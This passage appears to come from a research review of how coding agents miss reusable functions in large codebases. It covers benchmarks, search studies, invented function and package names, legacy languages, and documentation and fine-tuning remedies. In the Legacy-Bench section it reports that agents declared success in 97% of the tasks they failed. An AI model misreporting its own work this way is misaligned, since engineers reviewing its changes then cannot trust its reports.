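The main result, a 38-point gain from the list, is too large to be explained by chance. In the first turn there were no earlier functions to list, so the three versions were identical and any differences in their scores were run-to-run variation. Repository reuse varied by three points and the duplicated-chain rate by about five. The eight-point loss in repository reuse is probably real too, but the test used one model in one harness, and the size of the loss could easily differ elsewhere.

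### When a missed target is not a mistake

The reference solution determines what an agent should have reused, but there is often more than one good solution. Suppose the bank has a function, `payment_arrival`, that calls `next_settlement_day` and adds the cut-off time for same-day payments. If the reference solution calls `next_settlement_day` directly and the agent calls `payment_arrival`, the agent's reuse rate for that target is zero because only direct calls count, even though the agent reused the bank's code and arguably chose the better function.

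GPT-5.6 Sol designed the tasks so that a correct solution would depend on conventions inside the chosen functions. The agents nevertheless passed 71% to 92% of the tests while skipping between a quarter and a half of the repository targets, so many of the skipped functions were unnecessary for the result. No maintainers took part in the study, so it did not test whether they would still have wanted the agents to call those functions.

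Agents may also have reused less of their own code because some of it was faulty. Qwen3.7-plus passed every test in only about 30% of turns, so most of the files it left behind contained at least one fault. Agents were told not to modify existing files, so one that found a fault in its earlier function and wrote a corrected version would have acted sensibly but lowered its reuse rate. Ma and colleagues attribute the low reuse to the agents' disposition, since the code was in plain view. They could test this by comparing reuse of earlier functions that had passed their tests with reuse of those that had failed.

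The ban on editing also matters for repository functions. When an existing function does almost what is needed, a good engineer often adds an option to it. In RepoReuse, the agent could only call the function unchanged or write another.

These problems make the agents look worse at reusing code than they really are. The rule for re-implementation probably makes them look better, because it depends on shared calls and can miss copies. If `next_settlement_day` calls four helpers and an agent's copy calls three of them, the overlap is 75%, below the required 80%, so the copy doesn't count. Nor does a version with the holidays typed in by hand, which calls none of the helpers and would be the hardest to maintain. The rule may also have missed the seaborn case, since the turn-4 function uses seaborn's own grouping class and the part of the turn-5 file that Ma and colleagues print does the grouping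 another way. The rule can also wrongly flag code that calls the same helpers for a different purpose, but requiring 80% of at least three calls should keep that rare.

So by the fifth turn, probably more than 50.8% of chains contain duplicated logic. Agents also probably wrongly ignored a smaller share of targets than the reuse rates suggest.

### RepoReuse beside the DesignVerse scores

Across the eight setups, agents called an average of 60% of the repository functions they should have called. The close match with DesignVerse's 55% to 59% for unmanaged agents is largely a coincidence, because DesignVerse counts whole tasks. At 60% per function, an agent would pass only about 36% of tasks that need two functions.

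RepoReuse should be easier in some ways, because the models had very likely seen public libraries such as seaborn in training, and a charting library is much smaller than a system of over a million lines. But its targets are obscure by design, and its agents worked without tests or version history.

Unlike DesignVerse, Ma and colleagues record only whether the agent called the target, not what it did instead. They also gave their agents at least a general instruction to reuse code, while DesignVerse, judging by its description, gave its unmanaged agents no such instruction.

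RepoReuse makes DesignVerse's basic observation more believable because researchers with no product to sell found the same tendency in five Python libraries, using models that anyone can look up. RepoReuse is not evidence for the 92% that DesignVerse's own system scored.

### Stronger models and longer tasks

None of the four models was the best available in late 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that by November these two models led the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI. There seems to be no published reuse rate for either, and the RepoReuse results are only weak evidence of what those rates would be. The model that passed the most tests also reused the most, which suggests that reuse improves with ability. But in OpenCode, GPT-5.6 Terra reused no more of its own code than Qwen3.7-plus did, although its pass rate was eight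 points higher.

*When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Liu, Guan et al., 2026) tested somewhat stronger models on private business code, which is closer to DesignVerse's setting. The 43 tasks came from real development work in mature company repositories, and the typical reference change affected 1,465 lines in 15 files. GPT-5.6-Sol, the most successful model, fully delivered six of the 43. Agents often wrote individual pieces but failed to finish them or connect them to the rest of the system.

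Liu and colleagues also scored code quality separately. GPT-5.6-Sol received 94.3 out of 100 for naming, but only 68.4 for architecture and 58.2 for following conventions. The study does not report how often agents reused existing code, and its main score depends only on whether the code behaves correctly, so an agent could earn full marks even if it duplicated an existing function.

The best-known measure of progress in coding agents has the same limit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports a model's time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines this as the time people need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's original results, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on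 Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

This is rapid progress at finishing tasks. If an agent builds the payment screen with its own calendar and the screen works, that counts as a success on such a measure, just as it would if the agent had used `next_settlement_day`. A model's time horizon could double several times without any change in its reuse rate. Newsroom America describes weaker results on METR's tasks that require judgement, such as designing a useful evaluation. Deciding whether an old function suits a new job also takes judgement, but METR's results don't cover it.

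### Reuse in real pull requests

RepoReuse has no human baseline, and engineers who had never seen seaborn's internals might have missed just as many chances to reuse code. Researchers can compare agents with people by using pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers review before adding them to the code. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collects 932,791 pull requests that coding agents wrote on GitHub. Real pull requests don't come with a reference solution, so researchers who use them need a measure other than the reuse rate.

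Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for new functions that resemble old ones. They took 617 pull requests from a single Python project, crewAI, and used a model to turn each function into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the code does. The redundancy score of a pull request is the greatest similarity between any function it adds and any function the project already had:

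redundancy score = max cos(v(f), v(g)), over all new functions f and existing functions g

Here v(f) is the vector for f, and the cosine is close to 1 when two functions do nearly the same thing. Huang and colleagues used a detection tool to exclude functions that had only been moved or renamed. Agents' pull requests had an average score of 0.287, which was 1.87 times the average of 0.153 for people's pull requests.

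Agents didn't necessarily write 1.87 times as many duplicates, because the score records only the closest match in each pull request. A pull request with ten new functions has ten times as many chances of a close match as one with a single function. Two similar functions can also both be necessary, as when the bank has one date routine for London and another for New York. The result points in the same direction as RepoReuse, but one project is limited evidence for a general claim about agents and people.

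Reviewers didn't seem to mind the redundancy. In a larger set of 3,858 pull requests, Huang and colleagues used a program that classifies emotions to analyse the comments, and found less anger and disgust towards agents' code than towards people's. They infer that reviewers overlook the redundancy because the code looks plausible. They may be right, but they measured redundancy only in crewAI and emotions across all the projects, and didn't check whether the most redundant changes were the ones reviewers received kindly.

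*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) examined 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named something in the repository outside the proposed change. In one case, an agent had changed some documentation, and the reviewer suggested highlighting a different function, which already existed in a file the agent hadn't touched. Some of these comments point to a function worth reusing, and others to a convention or a file, so the 6.5% does not measure how often agents missed code they could have reused. The true share of comments that name something outside the change is probably higher, because the automatic method misses many of them.

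The odds of such a comment rose by 35% for every tenfold increase in the number of code files. Most of the rise occurred between small and mid-sized repositories. Above about 3,000 code files, where DesignVerse's million-line systems would probably fall, the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the trend continues. Farrag found a similar pattern in human pull requests from the same repositories, which suggests that people working in large codebases need these reminders too. However, the comparison is less reliable because developers often submit an agent's work from their own accounts and may have corrected it first.

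*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. Kraishan tracked 26,283 pull requests for 90 days after they were merged and found that none of five coding agents' changes needed measurably more follow-up work per line than people's did. Maintainers reversed 6.1% of the changes from OpenAI's Codex, 11.5% of those from people and 14.5% of those from another agent, Devin. If agents were leaving serious problems behind, some of those problems should have shown up here. But Kraishan didn't measure duplication, and the pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, when agents were much weaker. Ninety days is also a short time for this kind of fault to appear, since a separate holiday calendar, for example, does no harm until the holidays change.

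## Why an agent misses code it is able to read

The agents tested in DesignVerse and RepoReuse had access to every file in the repository, but they still missed many of the functions they could have used. Access isn't enough, because an agent also has to work out from an engineer's request which function, among tens of thousands, already does part of the job.

Suppose the London bank's payment system is 1.2 million lines of C++ and COBOL. In 2009 an engineer wrote a routine called `adj_amt2` in the C++ file `util7.cpp`. It rounds an amount to the smallest unit of its currency, such as a penny, a yen or a thousandth of a Kuwaiti dinar. When an amount falls exactly halfway between two units, the routine picks the one that ends in an even digit, so £2.345 becomes £2.34 and £2.355 becomes £2.36. The bank's accountants chose that rule years ago. The routine's name gives no hint of rounding or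 currency, and the only comment in the code is "ask JH about Kuwait".

An engineer now asks a coding agent to show the bank's fee, 0.25% of the amount sent, on the screen for overseas transfers. To reuse the routine, the agent has to suspect that it exists, search for it, open the right file, recognise that `adj_amt2` fits, choose it over writing new code, and call it correctly. If the agent had a 91% chance of success at each of these six steps, it would reuse the routine 0.91⁶ = 57% of the time, about the same as the unmanaged agents' score in DesignVerse's test. An agent that is good at every step can therefore still miss the routine in more than two tasks out of five. The real chances will differ from step to step, and an agent can skip most of the steps if it happens to open another screen that already calls `adj_amt2`.

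### Suspecting that the routine exists

The request mentions a fee but doesn't mention rounding. The fee on a transfer of ¥12,345 comes to 30.8625 yen, and an engineer who has worked at the bank for a few years will think of currency rounding at once. A model has learned mostly from public code, which usually handles this with one line that rounds to two decimal places. That line would show the customer a fee of ¥30.86, which can't be paid because yen payments are made in whole yen.

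A model may have already memorised where to look in popular public code. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from open-source Python projects. The researchers gave models a task's ID number and a small part of the bug report, then gradually revealed the rest, but never gave them access to the code. For every model, human experts found clear signs of memorised details, such as the name of a file that the fix would change, in more than 65% of tasks. In more than 18%, the model could recall parts of the fix or its tests. A model should have no such memories of a firm's private code, such as `adj_amt2`.

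To measure how much familiar names help, Chen and colleagues placed a translator between the agent and the code. It consistently replaced the project's own names wherever the agent saw them, including in the bug report. For example, `QuerySet` could become `LedgerSuite`. The program worked as before.

| Model | Tasks solved, original names | Tasks solved, new names | Increase in actions per task |
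|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 112% |

In another version, the researchers also reworded the reports and rearranged and rewrote some of the code. The agent used more than 80% of the extra actions to explore the repository. In one task from the web framework Django, it reached the same fix but needed 217 actions instead of 37.

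The bug reports and the code still shared the same words, so the agents could search as easily as before. They may have done worse because the code was no longer familiar, or because "ledger" is a bad name for something that queries a database and would confuse a newcomer too. Chen and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations with 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without all the changes, and it took only 8% more actions with them. This suggests that familiarity mattered more, but with so few tasks solved, the check could easily have missed a loss of two or three. Which explanation is right makes little difference to the bank, because its code is both unfamiliar and badly named.

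Some of what an agent needs is not in the code. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (Shepard and Albrecht, 2026) gives examples such as which files belong to which part of the system and which ways of working have led to wrong fixes. *Component-based Development for the Era of AI Coding Agents* (Bureš, Plášil and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent working on an existing system has to reconstruct the designers' intentions from code that wasn't written to record them. It is a position paper with little measurement behind it, but the bank provides an example of the problem. The rule that every amount shown to a customer must go through `adj_amt2` may be unwritten and known only to four engineers. An agent that opens two of the forty customer screens can guess the rule if all forty call the routine, but if only twenty do, it can't tell from the code alone which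 twenty are right.

### Searching a million lines

An agent that does suspect the code has a rounding routine will probably search for "round" or "currency", but neither word appears in `adj_amt2`. In 1.2 million lines, "round" will turn up hundreds of times, often inside "background" and "around". A search for "amt" would find the routine, along with every other line in a payment system that abbreviates "amount".

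The agent has to search because it can't read everything. Even a context window of a million tokens would hold only about a twelfth of the system, and a bigger window might not be enough. In *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models*, Maharaj, Menon and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about COBOL systems while varying the amount of code in the prompt. On a program that prices hospital treatment for Medicare, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 57% to 71% of open questions correctly with up to 256,000 tokens of code, but only 32% with 512,000. On one of IBM's internal systems, its accuracy stayed close to 50% at every length. These models date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better. The study also found that irrelevant code could lead a model to a wrong answer even when the prompt contained the right evidence, and most of a million-line system is irrelevant to any one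 task.

*SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of how agents search, testing whether they can find relevant code without asking them to fix it. It used 848 issues (mostly bug reports) from 203 open-source repositories in ten programming languages. The repositories averaged 759 files and 180,000 lines, less than a fifth the size of the systems DesignVerse tested. For each issue, the agent had to return the five passages of code it judged most relevant.

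The answer key came from successful repairs. Zhang and colleagues kept only issues that strong models had solved at least twice, and started from the lines that all the successful runs had read. A model then proposed a few additions, which the researchers checked by hand. The average key covered 4.3 files and 1,578 lines. On a sample of 150 issues, the researchers also gave each set of passages to a separate agent, hid the rest of the repository and counted how many issues it fixed. GPT-5.4 powered all the agents in this table:

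| Method | Files found | Lines found | Issues then fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 7.9% | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| Keyword search (TF-IDF) | 14.0% | 4.9% | 26.0% |
| OpenHands | 64.5% | 17.9% | 47.7% |
| Claude Code | 66.7% | 15.4% | 48.0% |
| Codex | 64.9% | 19.4% | 50.3% |
| CoSIL, a specialised search agent | 54.4% | 78.8% | 59.3% |
| The answer key itself | 92.3% | 95.3% | 59.7% |

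The general-purpose agents missed about a third of the files and more than four-fifths of the lines. The figure for lines sounds worse than it is, because five passages of 60 lines each cover only 19% of the 1,578 lines, and an agent that returns short passages cannot score much higher. CoSIL scored well partly because it returned whole files. Even with only the passages from Codex, the repairing agent fixed 50% of the issues, compared with 60% when it had the full key. The choice of model also made a large difference. In a single harness, the share of files found ranged from 34% with GLM-4.7 to 66% with GPT-5.4.

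SWE-Explore probably overstates how well agents find code they could reuse. Its answer key contains the code that agents read while making successful repairs. If every agent fixed an issue without noticing a useful helper function, as they could with one like `adj_amt2`, the helper is not in the key and no agent loses points for missing it.

A bug report also tends to contain better clues than a request for something new. In one of the issues, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reported that `fowlkes_mallows_score` gave a warning when numbers grew too large. Two of the three one-shot search methods returned mainly contribution guides and bug report templates, where words like "warning" are common. The third found the function but ranked it below four such documents. All five general-purpose agents found both the function and its test file. Unlike a one-shot search, an agent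 can look at its results and try again. Here it could search for the function's exact name, whereas the request for a fee on the transfer screen doesn't name any code.

The agent also has to decide when to stop searching. If it searches for "round", "currency" and "decimal" and finds nothing useful, the bank may have no rounding routine, or the agent may have tried the wrong words. Writing its own function at that point is reasonable on the evidence it has. *Agent Retrieval Bench*, a set of 427 search tasks from 25 repositories, includes cases in which the right response is to return nothing. The confidence scores of current search methods were poor at identifying these cases.

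### Recognising the routine and choosing it

If the agent does open `util7.cpp`, it finds ninety functions, including `adj_amt`, `adj_amt2` and `adj_amt_new`. *RepoNav* (2026) identifies comparing candidates within a file as a weak point of the usual search tools, which return either a flat list of code fragments or raw text. The agent can't choose between these functions by name, but reading the code might help. `adj_amt2` contains a short table that pairs 392 with 0 and 414 with 3. These are the international codes for the yen and the Kuwaiti dinar with their numbers of decimal places, and a current model would very likely recognise them if it read that far.

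Models also misjudge what unfamiliar functions do. In *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (2026), models had to work out what unknown functions did by trying inputs, and often settled on an explanation that contradicted results they had already seen. This overconfidence accounted for 43.3% of the failures of the three strongest models. At the bank, an agent might try `adj_amt2` on £2.345, get £2.34 and conclude that the routine cuts off extra digits. If it sticks to that view after seeing £2.355 become £2.36, it will reject the right routine.

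An agent can also understand a function and write a new one anyway, as RepoReuse found with code that agents had read in the same turn. One likely reason is how developers score agents. Zhang and colleagues note that the standard benchmarks reduce each attempt to a pass or a fail. If a developer also trains a model by rewarding code that passes its tests, a new rounding function earns the same reward as a call to `adj_amt2`. Writing the new function also uses fewer tokens. Five lines take perhaps 100, while reading ten 500-line files to find the existing one takes about 50,000.

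This explanation is plausible but untested. A developer could test it by training the same model with and without a penalty for duplicating existing functions, then comparing the reuse rates. A more innocent reason is that existing code can look risky to call. A careful human engineer might also hesitate to use a function named `adj_amt2` in a file named `util7.cpp` if it came with a warning about Kuwait and the staff directory listed nobody called JH.

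The agent can still get the call wrong. Suppose `adj_amt2` takes the amount as a whole number of ten-thousandths, so the agent should pass 308,625 for a fee of 30.8625 yen. If it assumes thousandths and passes 30,862, the routine reads 3.0862 yen and the customer sees a fee of ¥3 instead of ¥31. The compiler accepts the call because both values are whole numbers.

### Functions and packages that do not exist

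Instead of searching, an agent may assume that the bank has a routine called `round_to_currency` and write a call to it, even though no routine by that name exists. A model generates a name token by token, choosing among continuations that its training and the prompt make likely. Because programmers follow naming conventions, the most likely name is often the one that most programmers would have picked. The model is therefore much more likely to generate `round_to_currency` than `adj_amt2`, the routine's actual name.

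*Hallucination Inspector* (2026) describes an example from Android. A model had to replace an outdated call, `setAudioStreamType`, with its modern equivalent, and used a constant that doesn't exist, `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`. Android does have `CONTENT_TYPE_MUSIC` and `CONTENT_TYPE_SPEECH`, so the invented name combines a real naming pattern with a word from the old call.

*Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 Python files that Mistral and DeepSeek models had written for fast-changing AI frameworks. It found import errors, which are mistakes in the lines that load outside code, in 84 of the files. Of the 228 errors, 93 were attempts to load a real component from the wrong location, often because the framework's developers had moved it. Only 28 errors, in 25 files, were attempts to load something that did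 not exist, such as `OpenAIGym` from OpenAI's library. The 84% therefore mainly reflects how quickly a model's knowledge of these frameworks goes out of date.

The rate for whole packages (libraries that programmers download from a public registry) is lower. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, asked five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 about 40,000 programming questions each. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist. All five models invented the same 104 names, 54 of which were one character away from a real package. Four companies built the models, so random error is unlikely to explain this overlap. Churilov suggests that the models learned from the same tutorials, which often use informal names, and that they extend naming conventions too far.

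These invented names are also a security risk, since anyone can register one and put harmful code behind it. Outsiders had registered about 1% of them within six months, at least one with malware.

Even counting inventions is difficult. An earlier version of Churilov's list included 26 names from correct code, because a Python package can have one name in the registry and another in the programs that use it. Old private systems also have aliases, so anyone checking for invented interfaces in them could make the same mistake.

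A user's mistake can also lead a model to make something up. For *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), researchers asked 17 models how to use `dotenv-vault-lite`, a package that does not exist, and 16 answered as if it did. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. The question implied that the package was real, which makes the test harsher than ordinary use. But engineers misremember names, and one at the bank who asks for "the `round_ccy` function" might well get code that calls it.

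All three rates come from models answering from memory about public libraries. A coding agent can check a registry or run its code, so fewer inventions should remain in its finished work. A model has no memory of private code, so it must look it up or guess. There seems to be no published rate for private code, although *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) records an incident in which an agent called service methods that did not exist.

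### What a compiler catches

Before a C++ or Ada program can run, a compiler translates it and checks that the functions it calls exist. A call to the nonexistent `round_to_currency` stops the build, and the error message goes into the agent's prompt, giving the agent another chance to find `adj_amt2`. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) makes the general point that a check tied to the real environment immediately catches a call to a nonexistent interface.

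A public substitute passes the same check. If the agent adds a well-known public library for handling money, the library exists, its functions accept the agent's values, and the program builds. Tests in pounds will probably pass too, unless one includes an amount that falls exactly halfway. The compiler doesn't check which of two working functions the bank prefers. So in a system that agents can build, most inventions should disappear before an engineer sees them, while substitutes and home-made copies remain.

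Yet DesignVerse's result includes invented interfaces among the failures. Agents A and B may have been unable to build these old systems, which often need special machines or licensed compilers, or DesignVerse may have graded code that the agents had not yet tried to compile. In either case, the agents might make fewer such errors at a firm where they can build and test their work.

Python does not check most names until the program runs. Programmers can check them earlier with a static checker, which examines code without running it. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) found that such tools caught 14% to 85% of the library features that models had made up, depending on the model and the set of tasks. COBOL's compiler checks more than Python does before the program runs, but one COBOL program often calls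 another by a name that the computer looks up only at the moment of the call.

### What Ada, C++ and COBOL add

Models write better code in languages they have seen more of. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) compared four models on the same kind of short programming task. The models solved 59% to 89% of tasks in languages with plenty of public code, such as Python and Java, 27% to 84% in languages with less, and 0% to 1% in languages with none. COBOL and Ada presumably belong in the middle group. *CangjieBench* (2026) notes that Lua and R, which researchers often class as scarce, have long histories and still appear in training data, and the same is probably true of COBOL and Ada. There is an enormous amount of public C++, but a model won't have seen the bank's own dialect of it, with home-made text types and abbreviations from 2006.

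Old conventions also make the search harder. IBM mainframes limit program names to eight characters, so a COBOL version of the rounding routine might be called `FXRND07`. There may be no separate routine to find, because COBOL can round as part of a calculation. The declaration of the result sets the number of decimal places, and it is often in a separate file that dozens of programs share, so an agent that reads only the calculation cannot tell what it rounds to. Ada may be easier to search, since an Ada package normally has a specification that lists everything other code can use, and the compiler enforces it strictly.

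The most detailed numbers on old languages come from Factory, which sells a coding agent called Droid. *Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026), which Factory published in April, tested 12 combinations of model and agent on hundreds of tasks in six families of older languages. COBOL made up 46% of the tasks. The combinations passed between 16.9% and 42.5% of all tasks. On COBOL alone, GPT-5.3-Codex did best with 34.8%, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worst with 18.1%. Every model failed the same 44 tasks, 31 of which were in COBOL.

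Tchourakov and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to missing error messages. A faulty Java program usually stops and reports where it failed, but a faulty COBOL program often runs to the end and prints a wrong number. In one payroll task, an agent calculated a health deduction of $275 instead of $125. The error carried through to the totals, but 24 of the 29 tests still passed. Across the benchmark, the agent declared success in 97% of the tasks it failed.

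Factory has an interest in these results, and reports that its agent Droid beat the model makers' own agents. The models it tested are also several generations old. Factory contrasts their low scores with their results of over 70% on SWE-bench Verified, but Chen and colleagues found a lot of memorised material on that benchmark, so part of the gap is probably due to memory rather than the age of the languages. *Legacy-Bench* does not cover Ada, and includes C++ only as a language to translate into.

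Academic tests of COBOL show similar results but use much weaker models. On COBOLEval, a set of short problems, *COBOL-Coder* (2026) found that only 15% of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's programs compiled, and fewer than 1.5% worked. According to *COBOLAssist* (2026), a model trained specially on COBOL once outscored GPT-4 on this test with just 10%. The larger COBOL-Coder model, also trained on COBOL, scored 84% when translating COBOL into Java but 35% when translating Java into COBOL, which suggests that models read COBOL better than they write it. Ada seems to have no comparable test.

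None of these tests measures reuse, and the effect could go either way. A model that writes COBOL badly has more to gain from calling an existing program, since a call is short and the program already works. But missing a program may also do more harm in an old system. Tchourakov and colleagues point out that the code is often the only record of a business rule. If nobody at the bank wrote down the accountants' decision about halfway amounts, `adj_amt2` is the only record of it. An agent that writes its own function will most likely round £2.345 up to £2.35, and the engineer who reviews the change has no document to check it against.

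## What supplying company context changes

DesignVerse's 92% score doesn't show how much company context helped, because the model changed too. "Company context" can mean a page of rules, a search engine for documents or a retrained model, and evidence that one works isn't evidence that the others do.

### What company context can mean

The simplest kind is a context file, a text file of instructions in the code repository, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The harness puts it into the prompt for every task. The London bank's file might tell agents to take all payment dates from `next_settlement_day`, and an agent would see that line even while fixing the login page.

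In retrieval, a program compares the engineer's request with the firm's code and documents before the model starts work, then copies only the closest matches into the prompt. The comparison often uses vectors that represent meaning, so a request about when money will arrive can match a document about settlement dates.

With an index or dependency map, the agent chooses what to look up, so the index helps only if the agent consults it. Software builds the index in advance by recording where each function is and which other functions call it. An agent that comes across `adj_amt2`, the bank's currency-rounding routine, can look up its callers and learn that forty customer screens use it. The index that Bhola and colleagues tested for SuperAGI also records a codebase's structure.

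A catalogue is a short list of approved components, with a line on what each one does. A person decides what goes on it, whether the model receives it through a context file or through retrieval. If a codebase has three date routines, retrieval from the codebase may well return all three, while the catalogue would list only the approved one.

A memory stores notes or working code from earlier tasks and adds them to later prompts. Further training changes the model itself. After a firm fine-tunes the model on the firm's code, or on examples that use that code, the model may call `adj_amt2` even if its prompt contains nothing about the routine.

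Constantin says DesignVerse's system used retrieval in the test. The product also includes a catalogue of approved libraries and, according to ATC Network, models fine-tuned for each customer. The 92% could therefore reflect retrieval alone or all three kinds of context.

### What exact documentation achieves

In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the best case for retrieval, in which the model always receives the documentation for every function it needs. They used two public Python libraries from 2024 as stand-ins for private code that their models had probably seen little of. One library, ndonnx, works with arrays of numbers, and the other, numba-cuda, runs Python on graphics cards. Five programmers wrote 356 tasks, which needed an average of 4.6 functions for ndonnx and 6.7 for numba-cuda. Models attempted the tasks first with no documentation, and then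 with an exact specification of every function required.

DeepSeek-V3 solved 29.95% of the numba-cuda tasks without the specifications and 39.04% with them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models mainly struggle to use functions correctly, even when they have the right information. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Execution*, repeated the comparison with other models, and the two sets of results together look more mixed:

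| Model | ndonnx: no documentation | ndonnx: exact specifications | numba-cuda: no documentation | numba-cuda: exact specifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.2% | 37.9% | 30.0% | 39.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 12.2% | 44.8% | 26.1% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.3% | 51.5% | 52.9% | 53.5% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 34.9% | 56.2% | 52.4% | 56.7% |

Documentation more than doubled the success of two models on ndonnx but barely helped three of the four on numba-cuda. Li and colleagues point out that many numba-cuda tasks contain strong hints about CUDA, a popular system for programming graphics cards, so the larger models could solve about half of them from general knowledge. Documentation seems to help most with conventions that a model can't guess, such as several in the bank's rounding routine.

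Even with exact specifications, about half the ndonnx tasks remained unsolved. In one, the model had to convert its input into an ndonnx array before multiplying it. The specifications in the prompt covered both steps and stated that at least one input had to be an ndonnx array, but the model passed in the raw data and the program crashed. The equivalent at the bank would be an agent that reads that `adj_amt2` takes ten-thousandths but passes it thousandths.

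Zhang and colleagues also counted which functions the code called, which is closer to what DesignVerse measured. These are averages for three small models, including the results of a training method that the researchers designed:

| | No documentation | Exact specifications | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required functions called, ndonnx | 21.1% | 46.9% | 62.2% |
| Required functions called, numba-cuda | 26.1% | 52.6% | 55.7% |
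| Library calls to functions that don't exist, ndonnx | 26.3% | 1.6% | 4.3% |
| Library calls to functions that don't exist, numba-cuda | 8.3% | 2.4% | 3.2% |

Documentation nearly eliminated invented functions, but models called only about half of the listed functions, although the prompt stated that the task required all of them. A system with good documentation could therefore avoid most of the invented interfaces seen in DesignVerse and still leave many internal components unused.

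Real retrieval falls well short of the best case. Three retrieval methods found 19% to 23% of the functions needed for the ndonnx tasks and 4% to 10% of those needed for numba-cuda. One of the methods lowered a small DeepSeek model's success rate on ndonnx from 20.4% to 15.0%. These libraries have 179 and 725 functions, while a million-line system has tens of thousands. If DesignVerse reached 92% because of retrieval, its retrieval must be far better than these methods, or its tasks must have been much easier to match to the right documents.

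The models in both studies are old by late-2026 standards, and they could not run the programs they wrote. A coding agent would see the error about the missing array and probably fix it at the next step. The low success rates therefore overstate how many wrong calls would remain in an agent's finished work. They are a better guide to how often an agent would overlook existing functions, because failing to call one produces no error message.

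### Newer agents with a library to hand

In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer agents that could run their code. The 242 problems were in four programming languages, and an agent could solve each one with or without a library. Agents passed 86.4% of the tests with no library and 85.4% with a mature library written by people.

The library did make the programs simpler. Orlanski and colleagues compared each program with an expert's on four measures of size and complexity. On their scale, 100 means a program is at least as compact as the expert's, and 50 means it is twice as large on every measure. The average rose from 46.3 without the library to 61.5 with it, an improvement that test results alone would not have shown.

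The wording of the prompt made a large difference. GPT-5.6 Luna, in the Codex harness, first received a minimal prompt to use the library and write little code. It never opened the library in 24% of attempts, and it never saw 36% of the library names that the expert's solutions used. With a firmer prompt to read the documentation and keep its program a thin layer over the library, the unseen share fell to 5% and simplicity rose from 48.7 to 60.4. Luna tended to search for names it already expected to find, and an agent that searches this way would miss a name like `adj_amt2`.

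Sometimes the problem was in the library. Orlanski and colleagues examined 810 imperfect programs that agents had built on libraries written by other agents. They traced 64% of the cases of excess code to library functions that were too rigid or took too much code to use, and only 14% to missing features. A bank might help every agent and new engineer, without adding any context, by renaming `adj_amt2` to `round_for_display` and letting it accept ordinary decimal amounts.

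### Training a model on a private library

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to let the model practise. Private libraries come with little example code, so their method, PriCoder, has the model write its own exercises. It selects one to five functions from the documentation and asks for a realistic request and a solution. To cover the whole library, it favours functions that few exercises have used so far. A function that already appears in c exercises gets the weight

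1 ÷ (c + 1)^0.7

so a function with no exercises is about five times as likely to come up as one with nine. PriCoder then gives the model two or three finished exercises and asks for a harder one that combines them. It keeps an exercise only if the code parses, passes tests that the model also wrote, and satisfies a model acting as judge. The filtering is there for a good reason. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote 200 exercises without it, 46% had obvious runtime errors.

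The researchers fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 20,000 exercises for ndonnx and 6,000 for numba-cuda. Success on first attempts rose by 13.5 to 27.8 percentage points. The largest gain was 31.66 points, when a task counted as solved if any of five attempts worked. In five of the six combinations of model and library, the fine-tuned model without documentation beat the original model with exact documentation. Combining fine-tuning and documentation gave the best results in nearly all cases.

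Fine-tuning might explain DesignVerse's lead, since a small company's model can plausibly outdo a much bigger one at using a particular client's code if it has trained on that code. After training, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 48% of the ndonnx tasks on its first attempt, while DeepSeek-V3, which is about a hundred times larger, solved 38% with exact documentation. On numba-cuda, DeepSeek-V3 stayed ahead, by 39% to 36%.

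Training has drawbacks for the firm. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model for each library, and a firm would probably have to retrain whenever its components changed substantially. The firm also needs a model it can train, which rules out some of the strongest ones. The experiment does not show how much a leading model, which needs less help, would gain.

### Memory from running code

Li and colleagues wanted a similar benefit without training. Their system, MemCoder, runs the code a model writes and stores lessons from the results. For each library function, it stores the latest working code that used the function and a short guideline based on past failures. It does the same for each pair of functions in which one passes its result to the other. It also stores whole tasks, with either the working solution or advice on what went wrong.

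When a new request arrives, ordinary retrieval selects the documentation for up to five functions, and MemCoder adds its notes on those functions and on any pairs among them. It also adds up to two similar past tasks, which it ranks by

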